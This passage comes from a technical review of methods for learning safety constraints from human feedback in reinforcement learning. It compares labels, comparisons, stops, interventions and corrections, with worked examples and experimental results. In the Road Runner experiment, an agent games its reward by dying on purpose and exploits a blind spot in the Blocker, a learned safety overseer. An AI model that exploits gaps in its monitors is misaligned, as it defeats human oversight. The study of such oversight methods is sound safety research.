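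Their solution is to replace $1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$ with $\prod_t (1-p(s_t,a_t))$. In effect, every state gets the label of the segment it appeared in, and the program trains an ordinary classifier on single states. The best possible answer is then a simple proportion:

$$p(s,a) = \frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)}$$

Here $d_g$ is how often the state and action occur in segments labelled safe, and $d_b$ is how often they occur in segments labelled unsafe. The learned cost is 1 if $p$ is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

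Suppose a robot crosses a safe landing in six segments. In four of them it continues to the edge of the stairs, and the expert labels those segments unsafe. In the other two it turns back. The edge correctly gets a $p$ of 0, but the landing gets a $p$ of 2/6 = 1/3, so RLSF wrongly marks the landing unsafe.

This mistake would not occur with the original likelihood. If the landing has a $p$ of 1 and the edge has a $p$ of 0, all six labels fit these values and the original loss is zero. The replacement loss is infinite for the same values because it counts the landing as unsafe in four segments. Chirra and colleagues prove that the replacement is never smaller than the original, so making it small also makes the original small. But the replacement can be very large when the original is zero, as in this example.

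### What the safety guarantee assumes

RLSF should err only on the side of caution. An unsafe state never occurs in a correctly labelled safe segment, so its $p$ is 0 and its learned cost is always 1. A safe state may also have a learned cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. A policy's learned cost is therefore at least as high as its true cost, and Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy that meets the cost threshold under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost.

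This guarantee requires error-free labels. If an expert gets one label in ten wrong at random and an unsafe state appears in a single segment, there is a 10% chance that RLSF marks it safe. With three segments the chance falls to 2.8%, but repetition doesn't help if the expert overlooks the same hazard each time. The guarantee also requires every state and action to appear in the labelled data, because otherwise $p$ is undefined. In practice RLSF uses a neural network, which also gives estimates for unlabelled states, but the theorem does not guarantee that those estimates are cautious.

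Too much caution can also sustain itself. If the robot turned back from the landing three more times, $p$ would rise to 5/9 and RLSF would correct its mistake. But the agent now incurs a cost for crossing the landing, so it may stay away and never produce those segments. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this happened when they kept only the latest 100,000 entries of feedback, about two rounds' worth, and the policy became overly cautious. Underestimating a danger is easier to correct, because the agent goes there and the experts can label what it does. On a real robot, that correction could involve an accident.

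One remedy is to raise the threshold to make up for the overestimate. This improved performance in a task where a simulated car circles within boundaries. The guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, whose size nobody knows in advance.

With $k=1$ the overestimate disappears, since the landing would get its own safe label every time. Other guarantees for binary feedback, where the expert only answers safe or unsafe, also start from labels on single steps. A textbook result in learning theory gives an idea of what they can achieve. Suppose that one of $N$ candidate cost functions is correct, and that experts correctly label $m$ state-action pairs drawn independently from those the agent visits. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any candidate that agrees with all the labels is wrong for at most this share of the agent's time:

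$$\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

For a million candidates and a $\delta$ of 0.05, about 1,700 labels bring the share of steps the cost function gets wrong down to 1%, which is still ten steps in an episode of 1,000. This figure also applies only to the policy that produced the data. After the next update, the agent may spend most of its time in states the cost function gets wrong, especially if they offer a high reward at no predicted cost.

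Guaranteeing the safety of an agent that is still learning therefore requires restricting where it goes or asking new questions as it changes. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett and colleagues, 2023) and *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi and colleagues, 2024) belong to this line of theory. According to Chirra and colleagues, Bennett's work also covers how to choose questions so that experts answer fewer of them. But it needs experts to judge individual state-action pairs, and in 2024 nobody had yet adapted the algorithm to complex environments.

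### Choosing what to show the experts

RLSF reduces the evaluator's work by asking only about trajectories that contain at least a set number of new states. Continuous states rarely repeat exactly, so the program converts each state into a short code that similar states usually share, and counts a state as new if its code has not appeared in the labelled data. The questions automatically become less frequent as the agent runs out of new states to visit.

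One comparison tested the novelty rule against alternatives that chose trajectories either at random or by how uncertain the classifier was about them, with either a constant or a declining number of trajectories per round. The novelty rule did best, using about 1,950 queries on average while each alternative used 2,000, though the comparison had only three random seeds. The classifier was also less accurate on new trajectories than on familiar ones, which supports asking experts about the new ones.

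However, the rule does not help with states like the landing. The landing is no longer new after its first label, but only more labels could correct the mistake about it. An expert will see it again only if it is part of a trajectory that is new for some other reason.

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios, using a script that knows the true cost function as the evaluator. In seven of the eleven tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained algorithm that trained on the true costs. For Walker2d, a simulated walking robot that must stay below a speed limit, one label per 1,000-step episode was enough. RLSF's return was 2,783, compared with 2,947 for PPO-Lagrangian, and it broke the limit in 0.05% of steps.

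Labels for whole episodes did not work in every task. In the driving scenarios, an untrained agent behaved so dangerously that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe. In Point Goal, where a small robot has to reach a series of targets without hitting obstacles, contact with an obstacle is so brief that a label on a long segment hardly narrows down the cause. The evaluator therefore labelled every step in these tasks. With these labels, RLSF did nearly as well as PPO-Lagrangian in Point Goal, with a return of 24.65 compared with 26.16 and a cost of 35.08, below the threshold of 40. But this took 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps, or almost 7.9 million labels. A person who labelled one step per second would need about 91 days without a break.

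### Comparisons and rare large costs

Comparing two trajectories is much less work than labelling every step of them. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, use comparisons together with one safety label per trajectory. Like most work on comparisons, they start from the Bradley-Terry model. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the learned cost of trajectory $\tau$, the probability that an expert judges $\tau_1$ safer than $\tau_2$ is

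$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\left(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A difference of 1 in learned cost gives a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. The fit is then almost perfect, so widening the difference to 50 would barely improve it. The model therefore recovers which trajectory is worse but not how much worse. Safety labels can be treated the same way, as comparisons with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the threshold, whose learned cost is set to 0.

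Constrained reinforcement learning limits the average cost, so size matters. Say the true threshold is 20 and a policy produces these four trajectories equally often:

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 5 | 10 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| Learned cost | −3 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The learned costs have the right order and sign, so they match every comparison and every label. But the true average is well over the threshold, while the learned average is under its threshold of 0. A program that relies on the learned costs will therefore accept a policy that it should reject. Li and colleagues argue that safety costs often look like the first row, because one accident leads to others. For instance, a robot that has hit one obstacle may still be in a dangerous area.

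Their method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), adds a "dead zone" above the threshold. The label loss for an unsafe trajectory changes from $-\log\sigma(\hat C(\tau))$ to $-\log\sigma(\hat C(\tau)-\delta)$, so an unsafe trajectory needs a learned cost above $\delta$, rather than just above 0, for a good fit. This pushes up the learned costs of unsafe trajectories. Another loss term favours cost functions with more widely spread values, which made training faster and raised the final return in one task from 20.7 to 23.4.

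Li and colleagues prove that the learned cost of an unsafe trajectory is higher at every step of training with the dead zone than without it. They conclude that the distribution of costs has a heavier right tail. The proof follows a single trajectory's cost under the label loss alone, whereas the real program also fits comparisons and uses one network for all trajectories. "Heavier" here means only that more trajectories lie above any given positive cost, which would also be true if all the unsafe ones moved up by the same amount. In the table above, moving D from 2 to 3 raises the average only to −0.75, and D would have to exceed 6 before the program detected the problem.

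The result therefore depends on the size of $\delta$. In Li and colleagues' tests, 0.1 was too small to help much, 1 worked best, and 2 made the agent too cautious. PbCRL adjusts $\delta$ during training by comparing the share of trajectories it predicts to be unsafe with the share the experts label unsafe. If the experts label 6 of 20 trajectories unsafe and the cost function predicts only 3, it is underestimating the risk. This check is sensible, but it doesn't measure how bad the unsafe trajectories are. In the table, both shares are one in four, so the check would not reveal a problem.

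The experiments are more encouraging than these arguments suggest. In the Goal task with a threshold of 20, averaged over five seeds, the results were:

| Method | Return | True cost | Learned cost | Accuracy on safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs | 23.50 | 20.70 | – | – |
| PbCRL | 23.41 | 18.50 | 0.50 | 87% |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 24.26 | 26.97 | 0.12 | 85% |
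| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 | 89.52 | 83% |

The plain Bradley-Terry agent almost exactly met its learned threshold of 0, but its true cost was 35% over the real threshold. The accuracies are close, so they hardly predict how the agents will behave. In the Button task, plain Bradley-Terry was slightly more accurate than PbCRL (82% to 80%), but its agent's true cost was 50.78, above the threshold of 40, while PbCRL's was 37.51. PbCRL's average cost was below the threshold in all six robot tasks, while plain Bradley-Terry's was above it in five.

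PbCRL had help that a designer would not normally have. Of its 20,000 queries, 18,000 were about trajectories from an agent that had trained on the true costs, and a script answered all 20,000 without error. The other 2,000 came during training and improved the result. Without them, the true cost in Goal was 22.70.

### Why RLSF did so much worse in the second test

RLSF's return of 5.78 in Goal is hard to reconcile with the 24.65 that its designers report for essentially the same task. The later test's tighter threshold (20 instead of 40) does not seem to explain the difference, since PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs still had a return of 23.50 at 20. In the Push task, where the robot has to push a box to a target, both papers used a threshold of 35, yet RLSF's return was still lower in the later paper (1.07, compared with 2.68).

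The labels better explain RLSF's poor return. In the original test, the evaluator labelled every step. Li and colleagues attribute the poor return to learning from whole trajectories, and RLSF's designers had already found that longer segments greatly increased the overestimate in Point Goal and reduced performance. Under RLSF's rule, a whole episode counts as unsafe if it contains one bad step. At a threshold of 20, even an agent that meets the constraint may take some bad steps in almost every episode, leaving few safe episodes from which to learn which states are harmless.

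The learned cost fits this explanation. It was 89.52, more than four times the threshold, while the true cost was only 8.20. RLSF was evidently counting about 80 harmless steps per episode as unsafe, so the Lagrange multiplier would have kept rising until avoiding those steps mattered more than reaching the target.

The two tests also used different amounts of feedback, with millions of labels in one and 20,000 queries in the other, so the papers do not isolate the effect of segment length. A run with a threshold of 20 and labels for every step would help to measure it. For now, the 5.78 figure is fair evidence about coarse labels in this task, but not about RLSF used as its designers recommend.

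A third group also found RLSF cautious in most tasks. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, gave it the true threshold of 25 and pretrained it on the same data as their own method. In two versions of a task where a robot circles within boundaries, its average cost was 1.6 and 2.6. With a simulated car, the average was 33.8 in one version, with a standard deviation of 41.7 across eight seeds, so some runs must have been far over the threshold. The labels were error-free, so the cause may be the neural network or the policy training. PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the threshold in several tasks, even though it used the true costs.

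### Labels and comparisons for language models

For a language model, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the answer. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies constrained reinforcement learning to this setting (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). People judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model $r$, and the harmlessness comparisons, together with safety labels, train a cost model $c$. The language model then learns to solve

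$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer and $d$ is the cost threshold. The middle term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence that keeps the new model $\pi$ close to the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint during training. The plain Bradley-Terry agent in Li and colleagues' robot tests was an adaptation of this method.

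*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cost model should learn from labels alone. If an expert compares two harmless answers, the Bradley-Terry model still has to give one of them a higher cost, which can push that answer into the unsafe range. A prompt with $k$ answers has $k$ labels but $k(k-1)/2$ possible comparisons, so 20 answers have 20 labels and 190 possible comparisons. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, and they report a counterexample with only five answers.

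This could happen early in training. Suppose the scores of five harmless answers all start at 0 and the program adds up the losses. The least safe answer loses four comparisons, each of which pushes its score up by 0.5 (times the learning rate), while its label pulls the score down by only 0.5. Its score therefore moves into the unsafe range at first. However, the push from the comparisons weakens as the gaps between scores widen. The comparisons and labels are compatible, since scores of −50, −40, −30, −20 and −10 would satisfy all ten comparisons and all five labels almost perfectly. Whether the error persists depends on how long the program trains and how it weights the two losses. If experts compare only two answers per prompt, there is also just one comparison for every two labels.

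The experimental evidence does favour the labels. Pandit and colleagues had Safe RLHF's language model answer 1,000 prompts, scored the answers with both cost models and asked human experts to check them. The model trained on labels classified 786 answers as safe, and the experts agreed about 714 of them. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed about 86. The experts therefore agreed with about 91% of each model's safe classifications, but Safe RLHF's model classified hundreds of answers as unsafe that the experts considered safe. Pandit and colleagues believe it reacts to words such as "dangerous" even when they appear in a warning to the user.

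Better examples, rather than the use of labels, could account for some or all of the difference. The model trained on labels learned from 2,500 examples that Pandit and colleagues had chosen partly to include harmless answers with alarming words. Separating the two effects would require training the same network on the same answers, once with labels alone and once with both labels and comparisons.

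Pandit and colleagues found that a cost model trained with comparisons overestimated harm, while Li and colleagues found that another such model underestimated it. Both errors are possible because comparisons alone don't determine where the safe range ends or how far apart the scores should be. Labels help locate the end of the safe range but do little to set the distances between scores.

This is also a problem when turning expert answers into a safety preference distribution. If three states have safety scores of 1, 2 and 3, dividing by the total gives about 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. Scores of 11, 12 and 13 lead to the same comparisons between trajectories of equal length, but give 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36, which is nearly uniform. A designer could instead use RLSF's $p$, which lies between 0 and 1 and has a natural zero, but $p$ partly reflects where the agent tends to go next. The landing would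 have a third of the weight of other safe floor only because the robot often went from there to the stairs.

### Who sets the threshold

In RLSF, experts decide which steps are unsafe and the designer decides how many of them are acceptable. This division has some merit. A driving instructor can recognise tailgating, for example, but whoever is responsible for the cars should decide how much of it to tolerate.

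In PbCRL, the threshold is implicit in the experts' labels, because experts are supposed to call a trajectory safe only if its total cost is within the limit. The script in the experiments could do this by checking whether the costs added up to more than 20. A person would have to count collisions over 1,000 steps and agree that 20 are acceptable and 21 are not. If the expert regards any collision as unsafe, the program will learn a much stricter threshold than the designer intended.

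The labels also don't match the constraint they are meant to inform, because an expert judges one trajectory at a time, while the constraint limits the average cost over trajectories. In the example with four trajectories, the expert would call three safe, but the labels wouldn't show that the average cost is 30.

Low and Kumar avoid this mismatch by requiring a minimum share of trajectories to be safe, which the labels do measure. Their method, TraCeS, learns from one label per trajectory and needs no threshold on cost. It estimates the probability that a trajectory is safe up to each step, then scores the step by dividing that probability by the previous one. A step that lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4 therefore scores 0.5. The product of all the scores is the probability that the whole trajectory is safe, and the agent has to keep the average of this probability at 0.9 or higher.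 In twelve simulated tasks, the trained agents all had an average cost below the true limit of 25, which TraCeS was not given.

The designer still has to choose the required probability of safety, here 0.9. Low and Kumar say that requiring a probability of 1 would make the agent too conservative. Their final algorithm also discounts later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall in the probability at step 500 counts for less than 1% as much as the same fall at the start. An agent can therefore meet the constraint during training even if fewer than 90% of its trajectories are safe.

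For language models, the threshold can be set after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model fixed, has it write several answers to each prompt and selects the one with the highest value of $r - \lambda c$. It uses a small set of prompts to find the $\lambda$ that brings the expected cost down to the threshold. An operator can change the threshold by repeating this search, without retraining the language model, so a hospital and a school could use the same model with different limits.

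This makes it easier for the people who use a system to set its threshold, but they need to know what the numbers mean. A limit of 20 collisions is easy to understand, but a cost of 0.5 from a model trained on comparisons is not, so they would have to read answers with costs around 0.5 and decide whether those are acceptable. Chittepu and colleagues also describe two variants of Safe RLHF that replace its constraint on the average cost. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the model is safe, and RAD uses optimal transport to constrain the whole distribution of costs.

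## The view that experts should intervene and correct while the agent acts

An expert who watches the agent live can prevent a dangerous action instead of labelling it afterwards. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues point out in *Trial without Error* (2017) that an agent learning purely by trial and error has to try a catastrophic action, or something similar, before it learns to avoid it. If even one catastrophe is unacceptable, someone has to be ready to step in from the start.

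An intervention also shows roughly where the danger begins, unlike a label on a long segment. An expert who grabs the robot's arm is probably reacting to something that happened in the last second or was about to happen in the next. Interventions therefore produce examples close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, which are the most useful ones for training a classifier.

All this assumes that the expert is quick, attentive and right about what would have happened next.

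### Blocking an action before it happens

In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, the agent proposes an action and a person decides whether to let it through. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The program records every proposed action and whether the person blocked it, then trains a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. Once the Blocker is accurate enough on examples held back from its training, it takes over from the person permanently.

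The resulting safety signal applies to pairs of states and actions. Suppose the robot is in cell 1 of the corridor, with the stairs beside cell 0, and the expert blocks a move to the left. The program learns that moving left from cell 1 is unsafe, but cell 1 itself may be safe. A cost function can express this directly. A safety preference distribution covers only states, so the program would have to predict that the move would lead to cell 0 and reduce that cell's weight.

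Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari games, each with an outcome they declared catastrophic. Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours before the Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
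| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

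Road Runner was harder because an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent's ordinary exploration exposed a mistake in the safety signal. The agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it, and the Blocker failed to intervene, probably because it had been trained on few images like this. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

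Agents that received the penalty but could still complete the action caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate never appeared to reach zero. The main reason in Pong was forgetting. Even after mastering the game, the agent under the Blocker attempted the forbidden move about once every 80 episodes. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers turned off both learning and random choice of actions. An accurate penalty may therefore not be enough without blocking while the agent is still learning.

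These results cover only catastrophes that a last-moment change of action can prevent. In ordinary Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past the paddle. To prevent such a loss, the overseer would have to be good at the game and intervene before anything looked wrong.

### Stopping the agent

Stopping an agent takes less skill than choosing a better action for it. For this reason, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) only requires people to end a trajectory when it becomes unsafe. But a stop contains less information than a correction, because the expert doesn't say what the agent should have done.

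Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model a stop as a prediction. The expert estimates how much cost lies ahead if the agent continues with its policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and becomes more likely to stop it as that estimate rises:

$$P(\text{stop} \mid s,\pi) = 1 - \exp\left(-w\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} h^t c(s_t,a_t)\ \middle|\ s_0=s\right]\right)$$

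Here $w$ is how worried the expert tends to be, and $h$, between 0 and 1, is how far ahead the expert looks. Suppose $w$ is 1, $h$ is 0.8 and the robot is heading straight for a hazard with a cost of 1. The probability of a stop is 28% when the robot is five steps away and 55% when it is one step away.

In this model, a stop means that the agent was heading towards something unsafe. The earlier states, and even the current one, may have been safe. The model therefore handles the landing at the top of the stairs better than a label on a whole segment does. An expert may stop a robot that is crossing the landing towards the edge and leave alone one that is turning back. Because the program stores the policy along with the state, it can attribute the difference to where each robot was going.

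The agent starts with a prior over possible cost functions and updates it after each round of stops. In a simulated world with one goal and five hazards, Poletti and colleagues gave 100 rounds of feedback to an agent that had learned only to reach the goal. It then collected about five times as much reward as the best agent without feedback. The agents without feedback knew nothing about the hazards, so the result shows that the feedback was useful, but not that this way of interpreting it is better than another. The feedback also came from a program, which generated it with the same formula the agent used to interpret it.

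To test whether people stop the agent when the formula predicts, Poletti and colleagues showed 100 volunteers nine videos of the agent and asked whether and when they would stop it. They compared the answers with the formula for four of the videos. In three of those four, the median human stopping time was close to the formula's for at least one of several values of $h$. This supports the formula only modestly, since the best value of $h$ could differ from video to video. The volunteers picked a time step in a recording, so the survey did not measure how late they would have intervened live.

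### Which states a late stop should count against

Saunders and colleagues' overseers took an average of 0.8 seconds to process each observation, so a reaction delay of about a second is realistic. If a robot moves along a corridor at four cells per second and the expert takes one second to react, then when a stop takes effect in cell 10, the expert was responding to the robot in cell 6.

Common ways of recording the stop give very different results:

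| Rule | Cells the stop counts against | Cells recorded as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the moment of intervention | 10 | None |
| Treat every step without a stop as safe | 10 | 1 to 9 |
| Give the whole run one unsafe label | 1 to 10 | None |
| Allow for a delay of one second | 6 | 1 to 5 |

*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that applies the first rule by giving the agent a negative reward when an intervention starts. Reinforcement learning then passes some of this penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, cell 6 receives about 66% of the penalty if the robot keeps taking the same route, which partly compensates for the delay.

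The second rule comes from the algorithm on the poster *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023). It is the worst choice here because it records cell 6, where the expert became alarmed, as safe. The version in Poletti and colleagues' paper avoids this mistake by using only runs without any stop as safe examples.

The last rule is the most sensible of the four. Cells 7 to 10 should count as neither safe nor unsafe, because the expert had already decided to stop the robot and was waiting for the decision to take effect.

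The program still has to work out what alarmed the expert when the robot was in cell 6. Suppose exactly one cell is dangerous, every cell is equally likely beforehand to be the dangerous one, and the robot would have continued straight ahead. With a $w$ of 1 and an $h$ of 0.8, Poletti and colleagues' formula makes cell 11 the most likely location of the danger. If the program ignores the delay and assumes the expert reacted when the robot was in cell 10, the most likely location is cell 16. The robot may then treat cell 11 as acceptable, even though the stop came just in time to keep it out of that cell.

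In practice, delays vary. If they range from half a second to a second and a half, the expert could have been reacting to any cell from 4 to 8, and one stop isn't enough to tell which. Several stops on different routes would narrow it down. TraCeS, Low and Kumar's method for finding where a trajectory became unsafe, also relies on comparing many trajectories. Slowing the robot down helps too, because at half the speed it crosses only two cells during a one-second delay. But this makes training slower, and Saunders and colleagues note that some real tasks cannot be slowed down at all.

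### Correcting the agent's direction

A correction tells the agent which way to go instead. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the direction of the correction, not its size, so a driver can indicate "left" without judging how far. The robots use model predictive control (MPC), in which they repeatedly plan a short distance ahead, carry out the first step and plan again.

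The robot's safety constraint is $g_\theta(\xi) \le 0$, where $\xi$ is the plan and $\theta$ is a list of unknown weights. The program starts with a large set of possible weights and removes those that don't fit the corrections. It chooses each plan to minimise

$$B(\xi,\theta) = J(\xi) - \mu \ln\left(-g_\theta(\xi)\right)$$

where $J$ is now the cost of doing the task, so lower is better. The second term rises steeply as the plan approaches the boundary, and $\mu$ sets how much room the robot leaves.

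Suppose the experts want a robot to stay at least $\theta$ centimetres from the stairs, and the program is given only a range for $\theta$, from 0 to 80. Each centimetre of clearance adds 1 to the task cost, and $\mu$ is 10. For a clearance of $x$, the objective is $x - 10\ln(x-\theta)$, which is lowest at $x = \theta + 10$. The program uses the middle value, 40, as its estimate of $\theta$, so the robot plans to pass at 50 centimetres.

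If an expert nudges the robot away from the stairs, the program infers that moving outwards improves the objective for the true $\theta$, so $\theta$ is more than 40. The program also assumes that people correct a robot while it is still safe, so $\theta$ is less than 50. One nudge has reduced the range from 80 centimetres to 10. A nudge towards the stairs would have meant that $\theta$ was below 40.

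The second conclusion is powerful but risky. If the experts want 60 centimetres of clearance, the robot is already too close at 50, and the program will permanently discard the right answer if someone nudges the robot at that distance. Xie and colleagues expect people to correct the robot earlier, or to press an emergency stop if it has left the safe region. But their program learns nothing from an emergency stop. It restarts the robot in a safe place with the same constraint as before, and treats everything up to the stop as safe.

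With several weights, each correction cuts the set of possibilities with two flat boundaries. One of them always passes through the current guess, so the program guesses near the centre of the set to remove a large part of it whichever way the expert pushes. More precisely, it uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside. Xie and colleagues claim that each correction then leaves at most a fraction $1-1/r$ of the set's volume, where $r$ is the number of weights. If the initial volume is $V_0$ and the acceptable answers include a ball of volume $V_H$, the program needs at most

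$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(V_H/V_0)}{\ln(1-1/r)} \right\rceil$$

corrections. For a simulated robot arm with five weights, this gives 69, and the program actually needed 25 to 30. For a pendulum with two weights, Xie and colleagues report a bound of 17.28, but they appear to have left out a factor of $\pi$, and the correct result is 16.

The claimed fraction is also not a strict limit, because it is too small in low dimensions. With one weight, it implies that a single correction leaves nothing, but a nudge towards the stairs in the example leaves half the range. With two weights, it implies that a correction leaves at most half, but a cut through the centre of a triangle can leave five ninths unless the second boundary removes more. The practical effect seems small, since all ten pendulum runs reached the required accuracy within 17 corrections.

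The program can also detect when none of its initial possibilities fits the expert's view, because its guesses then move towards the edge of the initial set. When Xie and colleagues deliberately left the right answer out of that set, this happened after seven corrections.

The best evidence for directional corrections comes from experiments with people. Fifteen students each played two simulation games ten times, using a keyboard to guide a drone through a gate or a robot arm through a slot. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials in both games, averaging 15.7 corrections per success for the drone and 16.5 for the arm. The same students then pushed a real robot arm with their hands to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving. They succeeded in 84% of 75 trials, averaging 6.9 corrections per success.

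Most failures in the user studies came from corrections in the wrong direction. In one drone trial, an early mistaken "up" spoiled the rest because the program cannot restore possibilities it has removed. Delays between the correction and the robot's recorded position may have contributed to failures with the real arm. Xie and colleagues suggest allowing some slack in each cut or filtering out suspicious corrections, but tested neither.

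Even the successful trials taught the drone only part of the constraint. All its targets were higher than the gate, so it kept approaching the top edge and people corrected it there. The learned boundary matched the top edge but missed the bottom one, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a new target is below the gate. Similarly, a safety preference distribution built from interventions would be detailed where the agent had needed help and mostly guesswork elsewhere.

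### Warnings and reasons

A person who rejects an action may consider it dangerous or merely slow, and asking for a reason shows which. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier protocol in which the agent proposes two actions before moving. The person chooses one and adds a warning if at least one is unsafe. The program turns the answer into a target probability, for example 0.75 for an ordinary preference and 1 for a preference with a warning.

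This partly solves a problem with plain comparisons, which show that one trajectory is worse but not by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of 1.1 between the two scores, and a target of 0.95 for a warning would correspond to a difference of 2.9. Danger therefore counts for more than inconvenience in the learned scores, but the designer decides how much more by choosing the targets. With a target of exactly 1, the best fit would be an infinite difference, so the result depends on when training stops.

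Kazantzidis and colleagues' own method, DROPJ, keeps the reasons but gives up live supervision, which they consider too great a burden. It has four steps:

- A program learns a world model, a kind of simulator, from recordings of real driving.
- A person drives in the simulator for a few minutes and may deliberately visit unsafe places.
- The person compares pairs of short clips from these drives and says whether safety was the reason for each choice. There can be several kinds of safety reason, such as grass and potholes.
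- The program fits a reward model to the answers, and the car uses it with the world model to plan its route.

Kazantzidis and colleagues ran tests with real users on a simulated racing track and a harder version with potholes and other cars. They report that preferences worked substantially better than other kinds of feedback. Adding reasons could make the car significantly safer or make it prioritise the hazards that users had named, but this sometimes worsened driving performance or other kinds of safety.

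DROPJ removes the problem of reaction time because people judge finished clips. In this respect it resembles Chirra and colleagues' method of labelling segments between training rounds, but in DROPJ a person rather than the agent produces the dangerous examples, without anyone getting hurt.

### When the expert does nothing

An expert who does not intervene may approve of what the agent is doing, but may also be looking at something else, about to react, or expecting the agent to turn in time.

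Suppose a state has a 20% chance of being unsafe. An attentive expert would stop the agent there 90% of the time if the state were unsafe and never if it were safe. If the expert is certainly watching, one visit without an intervention reduces the chance that the state is unsafe to 2.4%, but if there is a 30% chance that the expert is not watching, the same visit reduces it only to 8.5%.

More silent visits help if the expert's attention varies independently from one visit to the next. But if the expert may have left the room for the whole session, ten silent visits still leave a 7% chance that the state is unsafe, and a hundred would hardly reduce it further. A program that treats each silence as separate evidence will soon greatly underestimate that chance. Poletti and colleagues' formula allows for an expert who misses some dangers, but it treats the misses as independent, so it has the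 same weakness.

One solution is to infer nothing from silence. Xie and colleagues' program changes the constraint only after a correction. Another is to make the agent wait for an answer. In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), an agent in unfamiliar surroundings offers two possible actions and does not move until its human "parent" chooses one, accepts both or rejects both. If the parent has already answered $f$ questions about these surroundings, the agent asks another with probability $p^f$, so it always asks the first time. After three answers, it asks 12.5% of the time if $p$ is 0.5 and 97% of the time if $p$ is a more cautious 0.99.

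This removes the ambiguity, but only for agents that can safely wait, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, and not for a car in the fast lane. Frye and Feige also replaced the parent with a program that answered every question perfectly, so their experiments don't show how patiently or accurately people would answer.

### The cost of paying attention

Saunders and colleagues estimate how long a person must supervise the agent by multiplying three numbers: the seconds a person needs per observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. In Pong, these were 0.8, 166 and 120, for a total of about four and a half hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days.

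Supervision therefore takes the least human time when the agent often makes dangerous mistakes. Pretraining an agent to be safer is sensible, but it makes collecting enough examples for a reliable Blocker take much longer. Rare dangers that appear late in a task also require long supervision. Saunders and colleagues estimate that someone would have to watch an agent explore Montezuma's Revenge, a large Atari game, for at least a year before it had reached all the ledges it could fall from.

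They suggest letting the person take a break while the agent is in familiar or clearly safe places. *UniIntervene++* goes further and trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, with a person as a backup. Both ideas are difficult because a program has to recognise danger or unfamiliarity before the person does. Saunders and colleagues note that such a program must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. If it misses one, the person will not be watching when they need to intervene.

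A program can also save effort by asking for different kinds of help in different places. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose among seven feedback formats. Five are basic, and the other two add the severity of the harm to approvals and corrections.

| Format | What the person does | What the program concludes |
|---|---|---|
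| Approval | Approves or rejects an action | The action is acceptable or unacceptable |
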